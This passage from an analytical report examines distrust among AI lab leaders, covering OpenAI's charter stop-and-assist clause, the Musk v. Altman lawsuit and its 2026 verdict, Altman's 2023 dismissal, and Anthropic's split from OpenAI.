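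Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He explained the post's argument that AI might improve very suddenly, and that if safe AI was also harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. Sutskever did not dispute this, and thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI's leaders had privately accepted a good part of Hassabis's objection, but the archive contains no reply to him.

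Each side's moves could easily look hostile to the other. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would try to kill the new lab by making its staff "massive counteroffers". In January 2018, Brockman described the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible AI, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman may have been right about the motive, but a suspicious person could see the same motive in almost any cooperative step by a competitor.

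### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI made its clearest promise not to race in the charter it published in April 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

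The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the draft that Altman sent Musk on 2 April, the definition covered only creative work. Musk, who had left the board by then, replied "Sounds fine".

To apply the clause, someone would have to decide that a project was value-aligned, careful about safety, ahead of OpenAI and likely to succeed within two years. OpenAI named no outside judge, so the decision presumably belonged to its own leaders and board, who could avoid the obligation by rejecting any one of these points. Less than seven months before the charter, two of OpenAI's founders had written that they feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. That distrust would have made it hard for them to call DeepMind value-aligned, although it was the project most likely to build AGI first.

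Even the definition of AGI is difficult to apply, as Willison (2026) shows in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI and Microsoft once tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits in a commercial contract, and later agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A similar panel could have judged whether the charter's trigger had been met. The closest thing OpenAI has is its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, but delaying OpenAI's own models is a different job from deciding whether to help a rival. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

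By June 2026, OpenAI had neither invoked the clause nor clearly withdrawn it, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it. In *Our principles*, dated 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company and did not repeat the promise. He expected instead that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. Under that approach, a competitor might pause but would not have to drop out. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guided its work, while its website still carried the charter with the clause intact.

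### Does a second lab make things safer?

The case for founding OpenAI depended on the assumptions that AGI was inevitable, that Google would probably build it first if left alone, and that one organisation with AGI and no equal could dominate everyone else. It also depended on the assumptions that a new lab could catch up and that competition would do less harm than the domination it prevented.

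Altman and Brockman had different ideas of how the new lab would help. In an email of May 2015, Altman wrote about someone other than Google developing AI first. That would still leave a single winner, so the benefit would depend on the winner being better than Google. Brockman wanted a balance of power. In answers he drafted for a magazine in March 2016, he argued that many agents with similar capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". This does not rely on OpenAI being especially virtuous, but the competitors must stay roughly level, which is also when they have the most reason to hurry.

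To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a lone lab has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic accident and, if it avoids one, a 20 per cent chance of using AGI to dominate. The chance of a good outcome is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent. Suppose a second lab reduces the chance of domination to 5 per cent but raises the chance of an accident to *a*. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.95 × (1 − *a*), which exceeds 76 per cent only if *a* is below 20 per cent. The second lab is therefore worth having if the race triples the risk of an accident to 15 per cent, but not if it raises the risk fivefold to 25 per cent. Someone who thinks the lone lab's chance of domination is already 5 per cent should not accept any extra risk of an accident.

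The argument can therefore justify more racing the more one distrusts the leader. But the distrust that justifies a second lab is also a reason to expect both labs to take fewer precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lone team would take full precautions, while two teams take fewer the more each dislikes the prospect of the other winning.

The founders' conduct partly supports the objection. Musk wanted to instil "a high sense of urgency" at OpenAI because of DeepMind's progress, and the need to keep up with Google became a main argument for taking investors' money. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Musk's Tesla, warned that OpenAI might be "making things worse". He argued that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research, Google could copy its advances and use them at a larger scale.

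The argument for a second lab can also justify a third. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for something like a race to build more powerful models. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between the two. Both claims are hard to test. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily, so there would probably have been some kind of race without OpenAI, though it might well have started later.

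The founders originally replied that staying out would not prevent AGI and that they would compete responsibly. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. The stop-and-assist clause made this attitude a promise, so the reply has weakened as the promise has faded. Altman and Brockman now put more weight on the balance of power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), they argue that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

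Events have supported the founders' view that a newcomer could catch up. In December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at 0 per cent unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. They did change, and no single lab dominates the field in 2026. But this competition also means that no lab can slow down for long on its own without losing its place. It's too early to know whether the trade was a good one, since most of the accident risk it may have increased is still to come.

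### Hassabis, Google or any single holder

The founders' fears differed. Altman's proposal named Google but not Hassabis. Musk's fear was the most personal, and he feared Page at least as much as Hassabis. He wrote in April 2016 that OpenAI existed so that AI would not be "controlled by any one company or person", but the following year he asked for control of the proposed for-profit company. This suggests he cared more about who held the power than about whether one person held it.

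Sutskever and Brockman came closest to fearing any one person controlling AGI, because they applied the same test to Musk, their own partner, as to Hassabis. Altman has since adopted similar language. In April 2026 he compared the pursuit of AGI to a "ring of power" and said he wanted "no one to have the ring" (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*).

The distrust was mainly about Google's power and concentrated power in general, with Hassabis as the person most likely to hold it. A better relationship with him would therefore have removed only a small part of the fear. Addressing the rest would have required limits on what Google could do with AGI and, for those who feared any single holder, the same limits on OpenAI.

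## A claim of betrayal: Musk, Altman, the lawsuit and xAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman each accuse the other of breaking a promise. Musk says that Altman and Greg Brockman took his donations to a charity and turned the charity into a business that made people rich. Altman says that Musk abandoned OpenAI and never provided the support he had promised. This dispute about honesty bears more directly on agreements between labs than the founders' fear of what Google would do with AI, because a leader who thinks a rival has broken one promise will probably expect it to break the next.

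### The 2017 negotiations

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money to compete with Google. In August, an OpenAI system beat leading professionals at the video game Dota 2, which persuaded the founders that more computing power would bring more progress. Ilya Sutskever testified in 2026 that the question of how to pay for "this big computer" was "the genesis of the for-profit conversations", according to The Ringer (2026).

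Musk was willing to have a for-profit company but wanted initial control. In an email that September, he proposed to appoint four directors, with three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or more. His four seats would be a majority on a board of seven but not on a board of 12, so the others had to trust him to let the board grow.

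Brockman and Sutskever did not trust Musk with absolute control. In August, Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between the founders, had told Musk that the two men seemed open to his having control for two or three years, but insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. In their "Honest Thoughts" email of 20 September, they told Musk that the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him, whatever he said about the final AGI. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and complained that his stated reasons kept changing.

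Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who paid for their start-up. Altman answered the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Zilis then told Musk that Altman was unsure how far he could trust Brockman and Sutskever.

In the founders' history, this is the clearest case of distrust preventing an agreement. All four men saw a use for a for-profit company, and a guarantee that Musk would later give up control might have been enough for them to create one. Brockman and Sutskever were still right to refuse if Musk did want lasting control.

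Musk had some reason for suspicion too. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his diary that if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months after committing to the nonprofit, "it was a lie". OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the diary selectively. The entry shows that Brockman saw how a quick switch would look, but it doesn't prove that he deceived anyone.

### Musk's departure and his money

Musk next suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, because he thought this was the only way to rival Google. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said publicly that he left because Tesla's own work on AI might create a conflict of interest.

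Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that OpenAI's side argued at the trial that he had promised $1 billion. In November 2015, he had urged Altman to announce $1 billion in commitments and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. But the offer had no timetable, and OpenAI said at its launch that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years. It is therefore unclear when Musk broke this promise, if he did.

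In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Musk knew about the arm from the start, and that month he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In September 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

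### xAI and the call for a pause

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later that month, he signed a public letter asking all labs to pause for at least six months before training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. When he presented xAI to the public in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

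Musk may have wanted everyone to stop but expected the others to continue, which is how a distrustful player behaves in an assurance game. He may also have wanted his competitors to wait while he caught up. Signing the letter required almost no sacrifice from him, so his signature is weak evidence for either explanation, and OpenAI's leaders had little reason to assume the more charitable one.

### The suits, the bid and the conversion

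Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. In November, he added Zilis and his own company, xAI, as plaintiffs, so both a donor to OpenAI and a competitor were now asking the court to restrain it. The case then had 26 claims, according to a court order that Law360 published.

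Musk asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block OpenAI's for-profit conversion until the trial. She refused in March 2025 because she considered it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. She also saw evidence that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit company, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered an early trial on the main claims because of the public interest in the conversion.

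Shortly before that ruling, on 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the OpenAI nonprofit. Altman publicly turned the offer down the same day, and the board rejected it unanimously that week. Even a failed bid could have hurt OpenAI, because the nonprofit was then planning to give up control of the business in return for a stake in it, and a high outside offer suggested that the stake should be larger. Musk's lawyers said that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI remained a charity. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) called the bid a sham and accused Musk of trying to slow the company down for his own benefit. According to a later OpenAI filing, Musk had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg about helping to finance the bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined it.

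In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but Musk's lawyer said the suit would continue. In October 2025, OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, Microsoft 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The foundation still formally controls the company, but UWA's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the result in practice as a profit-seeking enterprise with "a charitable shareholder".

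### What Musk had to prove

Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before jury selection. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained, along with one against Microsoft.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust can arise when someone gives money for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Musk had to show that his gifts had such a purpose, that he was entitled to enforce the trust, that OpenAI had breached it, and that he had sued in time.

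Musk claimed that he donated to OpenAI on two conditions, that it would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the judge called these conditions "consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission" but said the evidence for them was unclear. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the donations were unconditional. Musk's claim about open source is the weaker of the two, because Sutskever told him in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open over time, and Musk agreed.

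Musk's right to sue was also in dispute, because state attorneys general normally police charities, and California's had declined to join the suit. In an October motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk lacked standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. The judge rejected one version of this argument, ruling that Musk did not lose his standing by donating through an intermediary. In January 2026, she denied OpenAI's motion to end the case without a trial, according to the order on FindLaw. That ruling meant only that Musk had enough evidence to go to trial.

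The second claim was unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept gains they should in fairness give up. Brockman disclosed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI breach the trust, a claim that could succeed only if OpenAI had breached it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him the investments violated any commitment.

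Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and order the defendants to hand over their gains. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts the sum at up to $134 billion, while Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) puts it at $150 billion. Either figure is more than 3,500 times what Musk had donated. His lawyers justified this by comparing him to an early investor in a start-up, who may earn many times the original stake. The comparison fits a charitable gift poorly, and in April 2026 Musk asked that any money go to OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of 'Ambush' as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026), OpenAI called this late change a "legal ambush" meant to "recast his public narrative".

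### The verdict and the appeal

The nine jurors had only an advisory role, and Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision. Both sides had agreed to a verdict form that put the time limits first. The limits, counted back from the federal filing, were three years for one claim and two for the other. Musk would be too late if he had known, or should have known, of the alleged wrongs before August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second.

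Musk testified that he slowly realised what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. His own emails and posts made this hard to believe. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that jurors concluded he had enough information to sue years earlier. The judge immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

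Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, so the finding does not clear Altman. It means that if they did break one, Musk could have known long before he sued, which counts somewhat against his story of a long deception.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a brief or a ruling in that appeal. (xAI has a separate appeal over trade secrets before the same court.) Musk's chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on questions of fact, such as when he learned of the alleged wrongs. Gonzalez Rogers also said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

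### Altman's truthfulness and the November 2023 dismissal

Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on Altman's honesty, and the most important episode did not involve Musk. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman lost his seat as chairman and resigned from the company the same day.

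The board gave almost no details at the time. In 2024, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever had prepared a memo of about 50 pages for the other directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

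According to press reports from the time, the board approached Dario Amodei during the crisis about replacing Altman and merging Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

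OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, the company reported the firm's conclusion that the dismissal followed a "loss of trust" between Altman and the old board, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the accusations.

At the 2026 trial, Toner and McCauley testified about the dismissal. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in a video deposition that Altman had deceived senior leaders and sowed distrust among them, "creating chaos". Asked whether Murati was essentially accusing him of dishonesty, Altman replied "OK", acknowledging the accusation but not conceding that it was true. Several witnesses called Altman dishonest, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that he had "hardly emerged unscathed" from his victory.

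This is substantial evidence that people who worked closely with Altman distrusted him, and fairly good evidence that they had reasons. But the witnesses were not independent of one another. Sutskever testified that much of the material in his memo came from Murati. He and Murati now run labs that compete with OpenAI, and a former employee who called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a 2025 court filing had moved to Anthropic. Murati also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive despite her concerns, so she apparently thought she could work with someone whose word she doubted, at least when the alternative was the company's collapse.

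### Musk's motives

Altman's side told the jury that Musk had objected to a for-profit company only when he couldn't run it. Altman testified that OpenAI existed partly because its founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", whatever that person's intentions. The 2017 emails support the claim that Musk wanted control, but they also show that Altman wanted to be chief executive badly enough to worry his partners.

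Other evidence gave OpenAI a reason to doubt Musk's good faith. In 2018, Zilis asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. She added that the "trust game is about to get tricky". She later served on OpenAI's board while having children with Musk, and the public learned of their relationship only in 2022. Musk also admitted under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" used distillation (training one model to imitate another) on OpenAI's models. He called this standard practice in the industry.

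After the verdict, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Some of Musk's choices fit this account. He waited to sue until he owned a rival lab, and he continued after OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The remedies he wanted would have crippled xAI's strongest competitor, even though the money would have gone to charity. But a donor who sincerely believed that Altman had stolen a charity might have asked for much the same remedies, and Musk had complained about OpenAI's direction for years before xAI existed.

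His conduct just before the trial looks more like enmity. Two days before it began, he contacted OpenAI's founders to suggest a settlement, and Brockman rebuffed him. Musk replied that by the end of the week "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America". The message may have been a bargaining tactic, but it wouldn't have helped Musk recover any money for the charity. Musk could have had all three motives at once, and they call for different remedies. Clearer promises might have prevented the dispute over the donations, but they would do little about a wish to see Altman fail.

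### What the lawsuit did to cooperation

The best-documented effect is that private messages became public. Lawyers obtained Brockman's diary, years of emails and texts, and a message in which Altman asked Zilis whether he should praise Musk in public. Altman had apparently been trying to repair his relationship with Musk, and newspapers later printed the message. The fight over private records continues in a second case. In a February brief, OpenAI (2026) asked a Texas court to compel Musk's companies to produce more evidence.

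Leaders may now write less frankly to one another, though nobody has shown this. If a lab finds a dangerous flaw in its own model and wants to warn a competitor it is facing in court, its lawyers will probably want to review the warning first, and may advise against sending it. In the trust game, this lowers the payoff from cooperating even for a lab that expects its rival to cooperate. The effect should be strongest for informal warnings, which depend on speed, and weaker for agreements that lawyers would have drafted anyway.

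A trial can also help cooperation by settling facts. Because of this one, outsiders know what Musk proposed in 2017 and that xAI used distillation on OpenAI's models. But the trial did not settle the question that divides the two men, and the judge kept AI's danger to humanity outside its scope. Testimony about events years earlier is also imperfect evidence. Savitt told the jury that witnesses, nearly all of them on Musk's side, had said between 150 and 200 times that they could not remember something.

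Musk's alleged conditions were scattered across emails and conversations, and there was no agreed test for whether OpenAI had broken them. A written agreement between labs to pause could specify what is forbidden, for how long, and which outsider would judge violations. That would make it less likely that two people would remember the same promise differently.

Less than four months after losing the suit, Musk endorsed the same call for slower development as Altman. xAI also signed the White House accord alongside OpenAI. Both steps required little of Musk and xAI, so they are weak evidence of restored trust.

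Musk's companies accused Apple and OpenAI in a lawsuit of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. The case goes to a jury in Fort Worth in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters. Apple settled with Musk's side in September 2026. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that the judge refused OpenAI's request to see the terms. Musk's history with Altman may explain why OpenAI is still in the case, but OpenAI is also the defendant that competes most directly with Musk's own chatbot.

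## Doubt about a leader's honesty: Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, worked with Sam Altman for more than four years, and came to believe that he could not rely on what Altman told him. His distrust grew out of many small dealings with a colleague, whereas OpenAI's founders had mostly feared Google as outsiders. This distrust matters for agreements between labs because the two men now run companies that would have to sign them.

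Most of the evidence comes from three journalistic investigations. Kevin Roose published an article in The Atlantic on 29 September 2026, drawing on research for his book *The AGI Chronicles*. He interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat messages. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) summarise the article in Chinese. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman for The New Yorker in April 2026, using notes that Amodei had kept at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes their article at length in *OpenAI #16*. Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, wrote the third account for The Wall Street Journal. The three investigations probably relied on many of the same people, some of whom now work at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their sources were independent.

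### The "Countries" plan

Five people told Roose that in 2017, when OpenAI needed money, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed auctioning rights to its future AGI among governments. They reportedly reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell early. The plan involved the United States, China and Russia, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026).

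In December 2017, Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to oppose the idea. He wrote that it would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities, and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

Two people described the plan to The New Yorker on the record. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, said the premise was "what if we sold it to Putin?" Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, said Brockman wanted to create "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". A country that refused to pay would risk letting another country get AGI first.

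Brockman says he wasn't serious. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. The denial may be literally true if executives discussed selling only access or rights to a future system. But executives took the idea to at least one potential donor, and The New Yorker's reporters also relied on documents from the time, so it was probably more than a passing remark.

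According to passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, while 龙 writes that Microsoft's arrival as an investor ended it. Microsoft did not invest until 2019, so the employees' talk of quitting is the likelier reason if OpenAI dropped the plan quickly.

Amodei first objected to his colleagues' aims. He thought they were willing to do something dangerous, and they had described the plan openly enough for him to object by email. The plan was more Brockman's and Sutskever's than Altman's. The episode may have made Amodei less willing to trust any of them later, but it doesn't show that Altman misled him.

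### Altman's assurances

The dispute most relevant to agreements between labs concerned the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to help a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI. According to Tech Brew, Amodei's top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations over Microsoft's investment was to keep the clause. Helping another project might mean merging with it, so a Microsoft veto over mergers could stop OpenAI from keeping its promise.

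The New Yorker reported that Altman agreed to the demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. He confronted Altman, who denied the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it to Altman. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

The summaries of Roose's article give different accounts. According to 龙, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused to give up its veto. Amodei suspected that Altman had either conceded the point to get the deal done or never raised it, and had then lied to him. In 量子位's version, Altman promised to deal with the matter, failed to get it into the contract, and gave Amodei the impression that he had discussed it with Microsoft.

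These may be successive stages of one long argument, but saying that Microsoft refused a term is different from denying that the term exists. All the versions agree that Amodei asked for protection and didn't get it. The contract would show whether Microsoft had a veto, and the colleague could describe the confrontation. It is harder to establish what Altman knew. He may have missed a late change to a long contract, which would be careless but not dishonest.

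Another lab relying on the clause would have had the same problem as Amodei. OpenAI had published its promise, but not the contract that might have prevented it from keeping the promise. An agreement between labs might therefore have to cover what each company owes its investors, because even a company that signs in good faith may be unable to comply.

The next dispute was over customers. In 2020, OpenAI was letting selected companies test GPT-3, and Altman sent Amodei a list of the approved companies at his request. Amodei later said he had discovered a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. This story appears to rest on Amodei's word. 量子位 reports that he suspected managers of bypassing the safety review for commercial reasons, though the discrepancy could have an innocent explanation, such as an old list or a second team making its own approvals.

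Altman distrusted Amodei too. According to Amodei's notes, Altman summoned him and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying anything like that. Altman then denied making the accusation. Altman told The New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

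A series of doubtful episodes can reasonably destroy trust even if, as here, none of them proves much alone. The New Yorker acknowledged that Amodei's notes contain no "smoking gun". But suppose a reliable colleague breaks one assurance in five and an unreliable one breaks three in five. Someone who starts out 80 per cent confident that a colleague is reliable should be 57 per cent confident after one broken assurance, 31 per cent after two and 13 per cent after three.

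The assurances that the colleague honours should count too. Three honoured assurances alongside the three failures would leave the confidence at 54 per cent. According to 龙, Amodei began to record the moments when he thought Altman had misled him. Anyone who records only failures will end up more suspicious than the whole history justifies, though Amodei presumably remembered some of the good moments too.

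Other colleagues formed a similar opinion of Altman. VandeHei reports that many say he tells different people different things. An unnamed OpenAI board member told The New Yorker that Altman combined "a strong desire to please people" with very little concern about the consequences of deceiving them. If he does this mainly to please people, a competitor should discount what he agrees to in conversation but could put more weight on a signed agreement. If he does not mind breaking his word, a signed agreement helps only as far as someone can enforce it.

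### The negotiated exit

Amodei considered moving to DeepMind in 2019. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked with him on how models improve with size, suggested starting a company instead. By 2020, seven people were planning one in a private Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They discussed which researchers to take, where to find money, and how many chips they would need.

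Meanwhile, Amodei gave Altman his conditions for staying. The most important was that the safety team should be able to veto product launches. By one account, he expected Altman to refuse but hoped to force a compromise. Altman refused, and the group hired lawyers to negotiate what they called "the Divorce".

The two sides agreed that the group could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks and would then stop for a year. The group could also take some internal research documents. Neither side would disparage the other in public.

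In December 2020, Amodei announced the seven resignations at a company-wide online meeting. OpenAI immediately removed the seven from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops. Companies often do this when people leave to start a competitor, though it must have felt hostile. More colleagues followed, and eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* says about a dozen people left with Amodei.

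Altman and Amodei therefore reached an agreement when their trust in each other was about as low as it has ever been. It helped that the terms were in writing and that each side could see most violations for itself. A former employee joining Anthropic, or an insult in a newspaper, is much easier to notice than a secret training run. It also helped that OpenAI wanted to limit its losses and Anthropic's founders wanted staff and documents. The stakes were far lower than in an agreement to slow development, but the episode is good evidence that personal distrust alone doesn't rule out a deal.

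### Other reasons for leaving

Amodei might have left even if he had thought Altman was honest. He worried about how quickly OpenAI was commercialising its models and how easily commercial pressure could override safety measures. Some disputes were about judgement rather than honesty. In 2020, Altman wanted to let the rapper Kanye West test GPT-3, and Clark stopped it because he thought West was too erratic.

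The demand for a veto fits both explanations. Someone would want the power to stop a launch whether he doubted his managers' assurances or believed them but thought the managers were going too fast.

Ambition and wounded pride probably also played a part. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Hagey's account contains plenty of evidence for the safety explanation but also describes personal slights, power struggles and a constant feeling of being overlooked. Much of this friction was between Amodei and Brockman, so doubts about Altman's honesty can't explain all of it.

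Some former colleagues found Amodei difficult to argue with. One told Roose that Amodei would call something the morally right thing to do, which made anyone who disagreed appear not to care about safety. OpenAI's managers suspected him of using safety to gain control over decisions. People at OpenAI still describe the Amodeis as power-hungry and hypocritical, because they warn about AI while speeding up the race. Amodei's secret planning also gave OpenAI some reason to doubt his candour.

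Amodei has given a milder account in public. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he denied that he had left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed commercialisation. He said that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 and that the disagreement was about how to do such things. He thought it more productive to pursue one's own vision with trusted people than to argue with someone else's. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he came closer to the private accounts, saying that a company's leaders had to be trustworthy and sincere. He had promised not to disparage OpenAI, so his restraint is weak evidence that he trusted Altman.

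### What the split changed

Distrust probably made a difference to Amodei's decision to leave, but it is less clear that it made a new frontier lab inevitable. If he had gone to DeepMind, the number of competitors would have stayed the same. The founders initially imagined a safety lab of around 50 people and thought AGI would cost about $10 billion to build. Anthropic has since grown to thousands of employees. Distrust can explain the small lab, but the growth owes more to investors, customers and the founders' belief that safety research required the largest models.

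The split may also have hurried the release of ChatGPT. Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in June 2026 that Altman heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately told employees to speed up a competing product. A fuller version of the report, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), adds that OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. The rumour reached OpenAI in mid-November, and the company released ChatGPT on 30 November, about four months before the date officials had reportedly considered.

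Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude earlier in 2022 but held it back to do safety research. In terms of the assurance game, OpenAI moved first because it did not expect Anthropic to keep waiting. Altman might have waited longer if he could have asked Amodei about Anthropic's plans and believed the answer.

But rivalry is enough to explain the rush. A company can fear that a competitor will launch first without doubting the competitor's honesty, and few companies would tell a rival their release date anyway. Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had worried about rival companies in general, so a rumour about a Google chatbot might have had the same effect.

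After dismissing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's board talked to Amodei about a merger, but the talks made little progress. A former OpenAI executive said in a deposition that the board considered the idea only "extremely briefly". Sutskever, who was on the board, testified in 2025 that he didn't know which side had approached the other first, and that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

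The conversation would have been almost unthinkable with Altman in charge, which somewhat supports the view that changing a leader can make new agreements possible, but removing him was not enough to produce one. News of the attempt also infuriated many OpenAI employees, and their anger outlasted Altman's return. During the same crisis, a communications executive at Anthropic asked Amodei to delete an internal message in which he had called Altman and OpenAI "evil", in case it leaked.

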